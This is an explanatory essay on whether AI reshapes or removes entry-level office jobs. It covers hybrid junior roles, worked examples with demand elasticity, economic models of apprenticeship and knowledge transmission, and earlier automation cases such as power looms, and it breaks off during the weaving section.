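# Hybrid Junior Roles and AI: Whether Entry-Level Work Is Reshaped or Removed

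## What entry-level work consists of and what AI is said to change

An entry-level job is open to people with little or no experience in the field, usually two years at most. In offices, these jobs have mostly consisted of the simpler parts of larger projects. A junior programmer fixes small faults, a first-year lawyer reads through documents, and a junior analyst cleans data and drafts a report that someone else will rewrite. AI systems can now do much of this work. Some people expect this to lead to a *hybrid junior role*, in which AI produces most of the first-pass work and the junior directs it, checks it and combines it with other work. Others expect employers to hire far fewer beginners.

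### Output and training

A junior job produces work the employer can use now and trains a beginner to do senior work later. *Rethinking early-career talent in the agentic organization*, from the consultancy McKinsey, lists the usual entry-level tasks as research, documentation, data cleanup, basic coding, drafting and preliminary analysis. These tasks were also most of the training. By doing them, juniors learned to spot anomalies, test assumptions, recover from mistakes and decide when to take a problem to someone more senior. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) makes the same point about password resets, basic contract review and boilerplate code (routine code that varies little from one program to the next). Each task is worth little individually, but together they teach the judgment that a senior role needs.

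Junior workers also provide their output in exchange for training. Much of what an expert knows is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down and that people mostly learn by working beside someone who has it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), a paper in economic theory, argues that because nobody can fully spell out such knowledge, nobody can verify that the expert has passed it on, which makes it hard to sell under a contract. The novice instead works for the expert while learning from her. If AI lets the expert do the novice's share alone, the novice needs the training as much as before but has less to offer in return.

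### Tasks, exposure and two ways of using AI

Economists often describe a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine can take over. *What will our economic future look like?*, published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, uses a nurse as an example. AI cannot bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions, and it may chart vital signs or order supplies without her. It also creates new tasks, such as checking how well an AI system triages patients.

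*AI exposure* is an estimate of how much of a job's work AI could do or speed up. It is not a forecast of whether the job will grow or shrink. Researchers measure it in two ways, and the results differ a good deal. According to the investment firm Apollo (2026), nearly all the early studies used theoretical exposure, a judgment about what AI could do, whereas its own paper uses records of what people did with Anthropic's Claude models. *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (Angelo, 2026) describes Anthropic research in which actual use was only a fraction of what the tools could do.

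People can use AI to do a task in their place (*automation use*) or to help them do it (*complementary use*). An analyst who asks a chatbot to criticize her draft is using it as a complement, but if she gives it the data and forwards its output unedited, she has automated the drafting. The label can also depend on whose job is being considered. AI helps a senior lawyer who uses it to review contracts, but if she would otherwise have given them to a first-year associate, it has automated the associate's task.

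### What AI agents can do at the end of 2026

An AI assistant answers questions or makes suggestions while the worker does the task, whereas an AI agent carries out a multi-step task itself and returns the result. The spread of agents determines which tasks are left for a junior to do.

In *The future of agentic coding*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) described what coding agents could do as of January. Given a written request, an agent copies the project, edits several files, runs the tests, corrects its own errors and submits the change for a person to approve. One engineer can run several agents at once. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code the leading AI companies use, though four years earlier they could hardly produce a coherent line. *AI is rewriting the rules of job titles* (Grainger,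 2026) reported on December 1 that agents now draft first reports, sort data and write baseline code, work that used to fill a graduate's first year.

People still decide what to build, state it precisely, judge whether the result is right and answer for it when it is wrong. Checking may also be automated, though. Osmani mentions companies experimenting with agents that review other agents' code, with a person looking only at the end. Still, whole jobs are a long way from being automated. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in July, in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no occupation for which Claude handles every task listed in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalog of jobs and their tasks.

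### An illustrative week

The table compares how a junior programmer at a billing software company spent her week before AI with how she would produce the same output in a hybrid role. The tasks and hours are illustrative and don't come from any study.

| Task | Before AI | In a hybrid role | Hours, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bug reports | Reproduces the fault, hunts for the cause, writes the fix | Passes the report to an agent with a note on the correct behavior, then reads and tries the fix | 12 → 4 |
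| Part of a new feature | Codes a design that a senior colleague laid out | Writes a specification, divides the work among agents, reads and joins what comes back | 12 → 5 |
| Tests | Writes them by hand | Reads the agent's tests and adds the cases it missed | 5 → 2 |
| Documentation and updates | Writes and installs them | Corrects and approves the agent's versions | 3 → 1 |
| Review by a senior colleague | Explains and revises her own code | Explains and defends code that an agent wrote | 4 → 4 |
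| Meetings and questions | Attends and asks | Attends and asks | 4 → 4 |
| Total | | | 40 → 20 |

Her effort has shifted to the start and end of each task. Osmani says anyone who delegates to agents puts a lot of work into the instructions and the review, and not much in between. But she used to spend the hours in between tracing a wrong invoice back through six files of somebody else's code, which is how she came to know the code. Osmani also expects juniors to start more modestly than the table suggests, guiding a single agent step by step before they manage several.

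A junior analyst's week changes in a similar way. She used to spend Monday and Tuesday collecting figures and cleaning a spreadsheet, then build charts, write a draft and spend Friday on her manager's corrections. Now an agent returns the cleaned data and a draft on Monday afternoon. She spends the rest of the week checking figures against their sources, asking the client about oddities and reworking the argument. If March's sales are missing, she has to notice the gap in a finished-looking chart, whereas before she would have come across an empty column while entering the figures.

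The programmer now has twenty hours free. Most of the disagreement over hybrid junior roles is about what happens to hours like these.

### Moving up a level of abstraction

Supporters of the hybrid role often say that juniors will "move up a level of abstraction". The phrase comes from programming. Early programmers wrote machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor executes. Assembly language replaced the numbers with short names. High-level languages then let programmers write something close to a formula, which a program called a compiler translates into machine code. Later, libraries and frameworks supplied ready-made components. Each step let programmers ignore details they had once handled themselves, and Osmani presents coding agents as the next step, in which the engineer describes what she needs and the agents build it.

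In other office work, moving up a level means specifying and judging a result instead of carrying out each step. A paralegal who once read every page would define what makes a document relevant to a case and check a sample of the AI's selections.

The comparison with compilers is limited because a compiler follows fixed rules and programmers rarely need to inspect its output, while an agent has to guess at whatever its instructions leave open and can return code that runs but does the wrong thing. The person giving the instructions therefore still needs to understand the code, and Osmani expects engineers to work on it directly when an agent gets stuck. Checking an agent's work is probably harder outside programming. A legal memo has no test suite, so checking it depends on the reader's judgment, which a beginner has had little chance to develop.

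### Reshaped or removed

The consultancy PwC argues from job advertisements that entry-level work is being reshaped. "The story isn't that entry-level work is disappearing," its US chief AI officer, Dan Priest, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn’t disappear, PwC finds with ‘seniorization’*. He says AI takes on routine tasks, so employers put more weight on judgment, communication and leadership, and want them earlier in people's careers. In his view, the workers who do best will be those who can steer AI, question its output and put it to practical use. By PwC's count, openings for reshaped entry-level roles have grown 35% since 2019, while openings for traditional ones have shrunk 10%. McKinsey adds that AI can speed up a junior's development by cutting mechanical work if employers design the job for it, for example by pairing juniors with senior colleagues on real problems.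 Both firms sell advice on this sort of redesign.

The opposing view is that employers will need fewer beginners. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. Firms keep their senior staff and save money by hiring fewer beginners, then find some years later that too few people have learned the senior work. The evidence it cites does not isolate junior software jobs, so this is more a plausible mechanism than a finding. Aneesh Raman, LinkedIn's chief economic opportunity officer, has warned that AI is already breaking the bottom rungs of the career ladder.

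The best-known forecast of this kind is Amodei's warning, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2025), that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. According to Axios, he and others feared that companies would stop opening new posts, then stop refilling old ones, and then replace the remaining workers with AI agents. At the time, people were using AI mostly to help with their work, but Amodei expected a shift toward automation in perhaps two years or less. Open Magazine's *AI Could Replace Entry-Level Jobs Soon, Warns Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying that entry-level tasks would be "first augmented, but before long replaced."

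Amodei doesn't deny that hybrid roles will exist, but he thinks they won't last. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he draws an analogy to farming. When machines did 90% of a farmer's work, the farmer could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and farm wages kept rising. Farm employment collapsed only once machines did nearly everything, and by then people could move to factories. He bets "pretty strongly" against a similar recovery this time because AI is advancing faster than earlier technologies did and affects finance, consulting and law at once, so a graduate shut out of one can't easily switch to another. He adds that AI companies find out where a model fails and train the next one on those tasks.

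That last argument poses the biggest problem for the hybrid role, because the junior's remaining tasks are the ones AI does badly, and AI companies work on those next. It is weaker for tasks that exist because someone has to be accountable or a client wants to talk to a person. Amodei doubts that a preference for human contact will save enough jobs, but he is less sure of this than of the rest of his argument. In the same essay, he agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

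Amodei's tone has shifted several times since. In May 2026, onstage with the head of JPMorgan Chase, he invoked the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, treated this as a change of narrative but noted Amodei's caveat that AI is moving faster than any previous technology. In June, Amodei wrote that there was still a "decent possibility" of significant, enduring job loss and denied being a "prophet of doom". That month, Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) similarly said that some displacement might be intrinsic to the technology. In December,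 EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* reported that he thinks job risks could slow the rollout of AI in the United States.

This is less of a reversal than the headlines suggest, because the 90% argument was already in the January essay, as the middle stage of the farming story. In May, Amodei said more about that stage and less about what comes after it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has conceded more. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by now, and The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* quotes him as being "delighted to be wrong". The Decoder also pointed out that both men's companies were heading for stock market listings.

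The data so far do not settle the matter. McCrory found in July 2026 that unemployment had not risen among workers in highly exposed jobs relative to other workers, though he noted that hiring of young people into those jobs had softened. His finding counts against a collapse already under way. But Amodei's forecast runs to May 2030, and layoff counts do not include graduates whom companies have stopped recruiting.

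### Four claims that need separate evidence

When people say that AI will reshape entry-level work, they may be making any of four claims:

1. Junior tasks shift upward, from producing first drafts to specifying, checking and combining.
2. The number of entry-level posts holds up.
3. Juniors can do the harder work.
4. Doing that work trains them for senior roles.

Junior tasks can shift upward while the number of junior jobs falls, so the claim about tasks is separate from the claim about numbers. Suppose the billing company employs ten junior programmers, each with the week in the table. The output that used to take each of them forty hours now takes twenty. If customers want no more software than before, five programmers can produce all of it. Those five spend their time specifying and checking, and the other five jobs are gone.

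To keep all ten workers busy, the company has to find customers for twice as much work. In Amodei's 90% case, where each worker becomes ten times as productive, headcount would hold only if sales grew tenfold. Even growth across a whole profession may not preserve junior jobs. In Lichtenberg's example of law, cheaper services could bring in more clients and more revenue for the partners, even as the document review that once occupied first-year associates disappears.

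Juniors may not be ready for the harder work. Josh Bersin, who runs a human resources research firm, told Grainger that AI helps even the most junior employees generate sophisticated analysis without giving them the experience to evaluate it. Even a junior who performs well may not be learning much. The programmer in the example might approve a hundred correct fixes because the tests passed and never find out why the original code was wrong. McKinsey also sees a risk that juniors will become more productive without building the judgment that used to come from doing the underlying work.

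An employer could try to build the training back in. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* sketches a possible call-center career path in which a new recruit starts as a voice agent, moves on to escalated cases, then evaluates quality, designs AI conversations and finally supervises operations. At each step the recruit practices on the AI's output instead of on raw customer calls. The paper leaves open whether firms will pay for such career ladders or just hire fewer juniors and hope to find experienced people elsewhere.

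## Economic models of what happens to junior workers when their tasks are automated

Whether the billing company keeps ten junior programmers or five depends on how much more software its customers buy once software gets cheaper. Economists have a standard framework for that question, but it doesn't distinguish juniors from seniors. Several recent papers do, and they examine who is still qualified for a job after AI takes over part of it and who will train the next generation of seniors.

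### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) interprets changes in US employment using the task model, in which firms assign each task to workers or machines. Automation moves tasks from workers to machines, which reduces the need for labor (the *displacement effect*). It also makes output cheaper, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the tasks machines can't do (the *productivity effect*). New tasks that people do better than machines may also appear, which restores some of the work (the *reinstatement effect*).

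Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that automation always reduces the share of income that goes to workers and may reduce total demand for labor, while new tasks always raise both. Their model does not ensure that new tasks appear as fast as old ones disappear. Using US industry data up to the late 2010s, they found that employment growth slowed over three decades because automation displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing, new tasks appeared more slowly, and productivity growth slowed.

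### A worked example

Suppose a consultancy sells market reports. Each report takes 24 hours of drafting and 16 hours of other work, such as agreeing on the scope with the client. AI cuts the drafting to 6 hours, but somebody has to spend 6 hours checking the result. A report that took 40 hours now takes 28. In terms of the task model, AI has displaced 18 hours of work and created 6.

If the price falls in proportion to the hours, a report costs 70% of what it did. How many more reports customers buy depends on the *elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Call it ε, and suppose it is the same at every price. Sales then grow by a factor of 0.7^(−ε). Each report needs 0.7 times as many hours as before, so employment changes by a factor of

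0.7 × 0.7^(−ε) = 0.7^(1−ε)

At an elasticity of 0.5, employment falls by 16%. At 1, it doesn't change, because customers buy 43% more reports, which exactly offsets the hours saved. At 1.5, it rises by 20%.

The mix of work shifts by the same amount in all three cases. Checking and other work used to take 16 of 40 hours, or 40% of the job, and now take 22 of 28 hours, or 79%.

The calculation assumes that AI costs nothing, wages don't change and competition forces the firm to pass on all its savings. If the firm keeps its old price, it sells no more reports and employment falls by 30% whatever the elasticity. If the AI costs as much per report as four hours of labor, the price falls only to 80% of its original level, and employment drops by 12.5% even at an elasticity of 1. Workers then receive 87.5% of the revenue, down from all of it, as the task model predicts. The result also depends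 on whether the formula uses the elasticity for one firm or for the whole industry. One consultancy faces a high elasticity because it can take clients from its rivals by cutting its price, but the whole industry can't grow that way.

The calculation also assumes that the same people do all the work. Suppose instead that juniors used to do all 40 hours and seniors take over the checking. Juniors would then spend 22 hours on each report.

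| Elasticity of demand | Juniors do the checking | Seniors do it, at the same hourly cost | Seniors do it, at twice the hourly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −16% | −34% | −40% |
| 1 | no change | −21% | −35% |
| 1.5 | +20% | −6% | −30% |

The table shows the change in junior employment. When seniors do the checking at the same hourly cost as juniors, junior employment holds up only if the elasticity is about 1.7 or more. When seniors cost twice as much, the price falls by just 15%, and the break-even elasticity is about 3.7. Much therefore depends on who does the six hours of checking. A hybrid junior role keeps those hours with the junior. An employer who doesn't trust a beginner's judgment will give them to a senior, and then junior posts can disappear even while the total amount of work grows.

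### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

The worked example assumes that whoever did the old job can do what is left of it. Autor and Thompson (2025) drop that assumption in *Expertise*. They compare two occupations that computers transformed after 1980. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks checked stock against specifications and computed prices. Both did plenty of routine work that software could do, so a measure of exposure alone would suggest similar outcomes.

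Between 1980 and 2018, typical pay for accounting clerks rose from about $13 to $18 an hour after inflation, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Over the same period, pay for inventory clerks fell from about $14.30 to $12.40, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports these changes as a 39% rise in pay and a 32% fall in employment for accounting clerks, and a 13% fall in pay and a 175% rise in employment for inventory clerks.

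Autor and Thompson explain the difference by which tasks computers left to workers. They rank tasks by expertise and assume that a worker can do only tasks at or below her own level. They also assume that tasks are bundled, so everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks that remain. Computers took over the easier part of the accounting clerk's job and left problem-solving that requires training. Fewer people could do that work, and those who could earned more. Computers took over the harder part of the inventory clerk's job and left counting, stocking and weighing. Almost anyone could do that work, so more people entered the occupation and pay fell.

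Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 across 303 occupations. They scored each task's expertise by its vocabulary, on the theory that descriptions of specialized work use rare words particular to a field. Occupations that lost easy tasks tended to see higher pay and lower employment, while those that lost hard tasks tended to see lower pay and higher employment. The number of tasks had a separate effect on employment, which grew in occupations that gained tasks and shrank in those that lost them, regardless of the tasks' difficulty.

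How automation affects a junior job depends on which tasks AI takes over. If AI does the drafting and leaves the judgment to the worker, the job resembles the accounting clerk's. It pays better but is harder for beginners to get, because they lack the expertise it requires. If AI instead supplies the legal knowledge and leaves someone to talk a worried client through the paperwork, the job pays less and opens up to people with less training.

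Bundling matters to this result because a higher skill requirement doesn't help juniors if an employer can give the tasks that still need judgment to a senior and delete the rest of the post. The model also assumes an elasticity of demand above 1, so cheaper output alone would increase employment. Under that assumption, the fall in the number of accounting clerks has to come from a shortage of qualified people. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that customers may instead have had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Rising pay fits a shortage better, although average pay would also rise if the lowest-paid clerks left.

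### Why assistants favor the less skilled and agents the more skilled

AI can also advise people while they work, which affects juniors differently from AI that does the work itself. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) study both cases in a model of how firms use knowledge. Less knowledgeable people ("workers") take on jobs and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable people ("solvers"). Each person's knowledge is measured from 0 to 1, as the share of problems they can solve alone.

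Helping takes up the solver's time, which limits how many workers she can support. If each request takes half as long as a whole job, a solver can support four workers who solve half their problems themselves, or eight who solve three-quarters. In general, she can support 1/(h(1−z)) workers, where h is the time each request takes as a fraction of a whole job and z is the workers' knowledge, measured as the share of problems they solve themselves.

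In the model, AI is a supply of agents that all have the same knowledge. An autonomous AI can do a worker's job or a solver's, while a non-autonomous AI is in effect an assistant that can only answer a worker's questions. The pay below comes from solving the model with the values that Ide and Talamàs use in their charts: knowledge is spread evenly across the population, a request for help takes half as long as a job, and the AI can solve either 42.5% of problems ("basic") or 85% ("advanced"). Completing one job successfully is worth 1.

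| | Pay of the least knowledgeable person | Pay of the most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic AI, advice only | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Basic AI, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Advanced AI, advice only | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Advanced AI, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 |

An AI assistant that can't do jobs by itself helps the least knowledgeable workers most, because it solves problems for them without competing for their jobs. Its advice is also free in the model, since the computing power it uses would otherwise sit idle. An autonomous AI competes with workers directly, and anyone who wants its help has to pay what it could have earned by doing a job alone. It gives the most knowledgeable workers a cheap, unlimited workforce, whereas an assistant competes with them at giving advice.

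Another reason the least knowledgeable workers lose from a basic autonomous AI is that the best solvers stop helping people and supervise AI instead, which leaves the remaining workers with weaker help. Ide and Talamàs point to fieldwork in investment banks, where junior analysts grew more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that had once involved juniors.

Many people move up in this case, since everyone with knowledge below 0.76 is a worker before AI and everyone above 0.53 is a solver afterward. But some of those who move up earn less. A person with knowledge of 0.55 goes from routine work to solving other people's problems, and her pay falls from 0.66 to 0.57 because cheap AI can do nearly as much as she can. An advanced autonomous AI instead moves people from problem-solving into routine work. It raises pay for the least and most knowledgeable people and lowers it for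 those whose knowledge is close to the AI's.

Total output is higher when the AI is autonomous, so a rule that limited AI to giving advice would protect juniors but lower output. Most products fall between advice-only and fully autonomous. As agents take over more first-pass work, the autonomous rows of the table probably become the better guide to what happens to juniors.

Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, uses the distinction to reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Novices gain most in trials of AI assistants, but payroll data show young workers losing ground in occupations exposed to AI. In his view, the trials measure the effects of using AI to advise workers, while the payroll data reflect many employers using it to replace them. The outcome therefore depends partly on how managers choose to use AI.

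Nobody is unemployed in the main version of Ide and Talamàs's model because they assume there are always more jobs worth doing than people and AI agents to do them. When they let computing power outgrow the supply of work, everyone less knowledgeable than an autonomous AI loses their job. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, notes that whether the AI is autonomous matters far more in that case. With free computing, an expert-level AI that only advises people narrows wage differences, while an autonomous one could leave people with nothing to contribute.

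### Four ways demand for juniors could fall

A drop in junior hiring can have several causes. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, who ran a survey experiment with German managers, distinguish four, each of which should leave different traces:

- **Productivity.** AI makes each junior so much more productive that a firm needs fewer of them for the same output. Demand should fall for simple and complex junior work alike.
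- **Task substitution.** AI does the simple tasks that juniors usually get. Demand should fall mostly for simple work and hold up better where juniors do complex work.
- **Seniorization.** Employers keep the junior posts but fill them with harder work. Demand should rise for juniors who already have skills once expected of experienced staff.
- **Senior–AI complementarity.** Seniors delegate to AI what they used to delegate to juniors, then supervise it. Demand should rise for seniors, and employers should care more about human oversight when the work is complex.

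The productivity mechanism is the only one where AI helps juniors with their work and some of them still lose their jobs. This happens only if customers don't want much more output, which in the worked example means an elasticity below 1. Senior–AI complementarity can reduce junior hiring even when demand is strong, as in the columns of the earlier table where seniors do the checking.

The mechanisms can also operate together, which makes them hard to separate in practice. A firm might automate the simple tasks, give the harder ones to two juniors instead of five, and have a senior supervise the AI. Its hiring figures would show three fewer juniors without showing the reasons for the drop.

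### Hiring freezes and the supply of seniors

All these models treat the supply of senior workers as given, so they leave out the later shortage of seniors described in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models firms whose juniors learn by doing tasks and become seniors with some probability each period.

In the long run, juniors who become seniors have to replace the seniors who leave, and this fixes the ratio of juniors to seniors. Suppose each year 20% of seniors and 20% of juniors leave, and each junior who stays has a 10% chance of learning enough to become a senior. Keeping the number of seniors steady then takes 0.2/(0.8 × 0.1) = 2.5 juniors for every senior.

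Productivity doesn't appear in that calculation. If AI only makes people more productive, firms freeze junior hiring for a while because their existing seniors can cover more of the work. Later they run short of seniors and hire a wave of juniors, and they may alternate between freezes and waves before the old ratio of juniors to seniors returns. Juniors who graduate during the freeze form what Friebel and colleagues call a "lost cohort", while the next group benefits from the shortage. Even after the ratio recovers, each firm employs fewer people in total, because the basic model gives it a fixed number of tasks.

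If AI helps juniors learn faster, the ratio of juniors to seniors falls permanently. Doubling a junior's chance of becoming a senior to 20% cuts the ratio from 2.5 to 1.25. McKinsey hopes that AI will speed up junior development, which would benefit each junior who gets a post but would also mean that a firm needs fewer juniors to replace its seniors.

### Who the juniors learn from

In the model by Friebel and colleagues, any senior is as good as any other. Enrique Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* lets experts differ in skill, so it matters which of them a novice works for. The model works as follows:

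1. People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices start out identical and have no savings.
2. An expert runs a project made up of routine tasks. Machines do the tasks they can, novices do the rest, and each project needs more than one novice.
3. A novice picks up the skill of the expert she works for and has that skill herself in the next period.
4. Novices therefore compete for the best experts. They have no money, and no lender can repossess what they learn, so they can't borrow to pay for a place. All they can offer is to work for less.
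5. Wages can't fall below zero. Even at that wage, the best experts have more applicants than places.

In Ide's model, the zero wage can stand for an unpaid kitchen placement or for the low effective pay of a junior banker who works long hours. The economy grows because the best experts train more than one novice each, so their skill spreads from one generation to the next. The weakest experts can't hire novices at a profit, and their skills die out.

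Now suppose that machines learn to do some of the novices' tasks. In Ide's illustration, a project that needed 1.7 novices now needs 1.2. With 100 experts and 100 novices, the best 59 experts used to employ all the novices, but now they have room for only about 71. The other 29 go to the next 24 experts, who weren't skilled enough to run a profitable project before but can now that novices are available. All the novices still have jobs, but these 29 learn from less skilled experts than any novice did before.

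Output immediately jumps by 68% in this illustration, partly because machines are more productive than novices and partly because more experts are running projects. But skill spreads more slowly, and growth per period drops from about 30% to 10%. After three periods the gain is gone, and output then falls further and further behind what it would have been. So the number of entry-level jobs can stay steady while the training they provide gets worse. In this model, training gets worse even though novices get as much hands-on practice as before.

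The market doesn't prevent this because of the wage floor. When a top expert replaces a novice with a machine, the expert gains output today, but the novice loses the better skills they would have had throughout their career. If novices could borrow, some would pay enough to keep their places. But they can only offer their labor, which automation has made less valuable, so the expert has no reason to consider their loss. Society as a whole ends up worse off if the weight it gives to future income is above a certain threshold, because the later losses then outweigh the immediate gain.

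The result also depends on the assumption that routine tasks are what bring novices into contact with experts. Ide extends the model to include tasks that teach novices nothing, and automating those does no harm. A junior who formats slides alone, for example, probably learns little from a partner. New tasks reverse the result if they need novices and are productive enough for experts to adopt them. The best experts then take on more novices, and growth speeds up. Ide's example is the spreadsheet, which automated arithmetic but gave junior analysts data to standardize and formulas to audit.

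No study has yet tracked whether AI is moving juniors from better mentors to worse ones. Ide cites press reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, which is thin evidence. The evidence that a first placement matters is stronger. Economists who entered a weak academic job market got lower-ranked first posts and were less productive researchers years later. In another study, young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

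### When an expert can supervise more novices

The main version of Ide's model fixes the number of projects an expert can run, but he then relaxes this assumption. If machines need less supervision than novices, automation frees some of the expert's time and she can take on more projects. Suppose she runs two projects with three novices each, and automation cuts the number to two per project. She then trains four novices instead of six if she still runs two projects, six if she runs three, and eight if she runs four. If the best experts expand enough to train more novices than before, automation helps skills spread and raises growth.

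This requires machines that are much more productive than novices. If they are only slightly better, they save the expert little time while still taking the novices' places. It also depends on how supervision adds up across tasks. If the expert's time depends mainly on the hardest tasks to supervise, which in the model are the novices', even an excellent machine frees very little of it. Researchers can use workplace records to measure whether human review is a bottleneck of this kind. Ide thinks the payroll evidence so far looks more like displacement than expansion.

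In a hybrid junior role, a senior's attention may matter more than the AI's speed. If each junior brings a senior four times as many AI drafts to review, the senior may be able to supervise fewer juniors.

### When apprenticeship still pays

In Ide's model, experts always pass on their full skill to the novices they employ. In practice, seniors can choose how much to teach and how quickly, and employers can decide that training isn't worth the cost. Garicano's essay *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent, explains why the training arrangement is fragile. Economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms won't pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the worker once she has them. Junior work gets around this problem by covering the cost of training. For example, a law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour while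 she learns.

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models what happens to this bargain when AI can do the basic work. As in Ide's model, the apprentice has no money and can't promise to pay later. AI does basic work almost for free, which raises the floor, the level of knowledge below which an apprentice adds nothing. It may also raise the ceiling by making a fully trained person more productive. The effect on training depends on the ratio of a trained graduate's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above the mathematical constant *e*, about 2.72, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

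A simplified version of the calculation shows where *e* comes from. The apprentice can leave at any time and take what she knows with her, so the master teaches her gradually and keeps what she produces in the meantime. She stays because she still has something to learn, but the wait is worthwhile only if the value of what she already knows grows at the interest rate, r. If a graduate produces 1 unit a year, an apprentice with T years of training left produces e^(−rT).

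The master chooses how long to make the apprenticeship. A longer one gives him more years of the apprentice's work, but she has to start out knowing less. The present value of everything she produces for him is T × e^(−rT), where T is the length of the apprenticeship in years and r is the annual interest rate. This value is largest when T = 1/r, or ten years at an interest rate of 10%. At the start of an apprenticeship of that length, she produces 1/e, or 37%, of what a graduate does.

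If AI makes a novice useless only when she produces less than 30% of a graduate's output, the apprenticeship can go ahead as before, because she starts above that level. The ratio of a graduate's output to this floor is 3.3. If AI improves until the floor reaches 50%, the ratio falls to 2, and she has to start at 50% to be of any use. The master has less left to sell her, so training shrinks from ten years to about seven. If AI keeps raising the floor while a graduate's output stays the same, apprenticeships keep getting shorter until they no longer cover the cost of taking someone on.

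When the ratio is below *e*, apprenticeships are no longer guaranteed to be as profitable as before, but they can continue, because a higher ceiling can still make a shorter one worthwhile. Garicano adds that the risk of collapse is greatest where it costs a lot to bring on a new person. An earlier summary by Garicano and Rayo defined the ratio slightly differently, as the value of a graduate working with AI relative to what AI produces alone, which an employer could estimate more easily. If AI alone does work worth $60 an hour and a trained associate using it produces $240, the ratio is 4. If AI improves to $120 and the associate to $270, the ratio drops to 2.25, even though both have become more productive.

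Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes the model and includes comments from Rayo, who calls it a race between the floor and the ceiling. In a law firm, AI takes over the paperwork, so associates start on more advanced work that the firm can bill at higher rates. They also finish their training sooner, which leaves the partners less time to profit from them. The hybrid junior role combines more advanced early work with shorter training, so by this logic better first-year work isn't enough reason for a firm to hire.

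Most of the remedies follow from the assumptions. Apprentices would have another way to pay for their training if they could commit to working for lower pay afterward. Governments could lend them the money or subsidize the posts, and Ide likewise suggests subsidies for junior jobs with good mentors. Rayo prefers that universities bring students above the floor before they start work, emphasizing general principles that help people direct AI and judge its output. But the floor rises whenever AI improves, so universities would have to keep raising the level students reach by graduation.

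## Earlier automation of entry-level jobs, from power looms to programming

In the economic models, the number of junior jobs depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall and on whom employers trust with the remaining work. Nobody can measure either yet for AI, but there are records of earlier automation. Five cases come up repeatedly in arguments about AI, and the same questions apply to each: what beginners used to do, what the machine took over, what the new entry-level job was, how many of those jobs there were, who got them, what they paid and how long the change took.

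| Entry-level job | What the machine took over | What was left for people | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weaver | Making the cloth | Tending several looms, refilling shuttles, mending threads | 1810s to about 1900 |
| Telephone operator | Connecting local calls | Long-distance, information and emergency calls | Late 1910s to 1978 |
| Check processor | Steps that fixed rules could describe | Narrow tasks on one floor of the bank, problem-solving on another | 1990s |
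| Bank teller | Paying out cash, taking deposits | Selling services, helping with unusual requests | 1970s to 2000s |
| Human computer | Arithmetic, and later translation into machine code | Planning and writing programs | 1940s to 1960s |

### Weavers who learned to run several looms

On a handloom, the weaver raised and lowered the lengthwise threads, passed a shuttle carrying the cross thread between them and beat each new thread into place. The first power looms did all of this, leaving the weaver the work that came up when a loom stopped, such as replacing an empty shuttle or mending a broken thread. In *More Machines or Better Machines?*, the economist James Bessen (2008) calculated that an American weaver tending seven or eight power looms in 1902 made over 25 times as much cloth per hour as one working a single handloom in 1802.

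Of the five cases, tending power looms looks most like running several AI agents as a junior. A stopped loom produced nothing, so output depended on how quickly the weaver noticed and fixed faults. A beginner might keep her looms running only 20% of the time, because she worked slowly, caused some faults herself and spotted others late.

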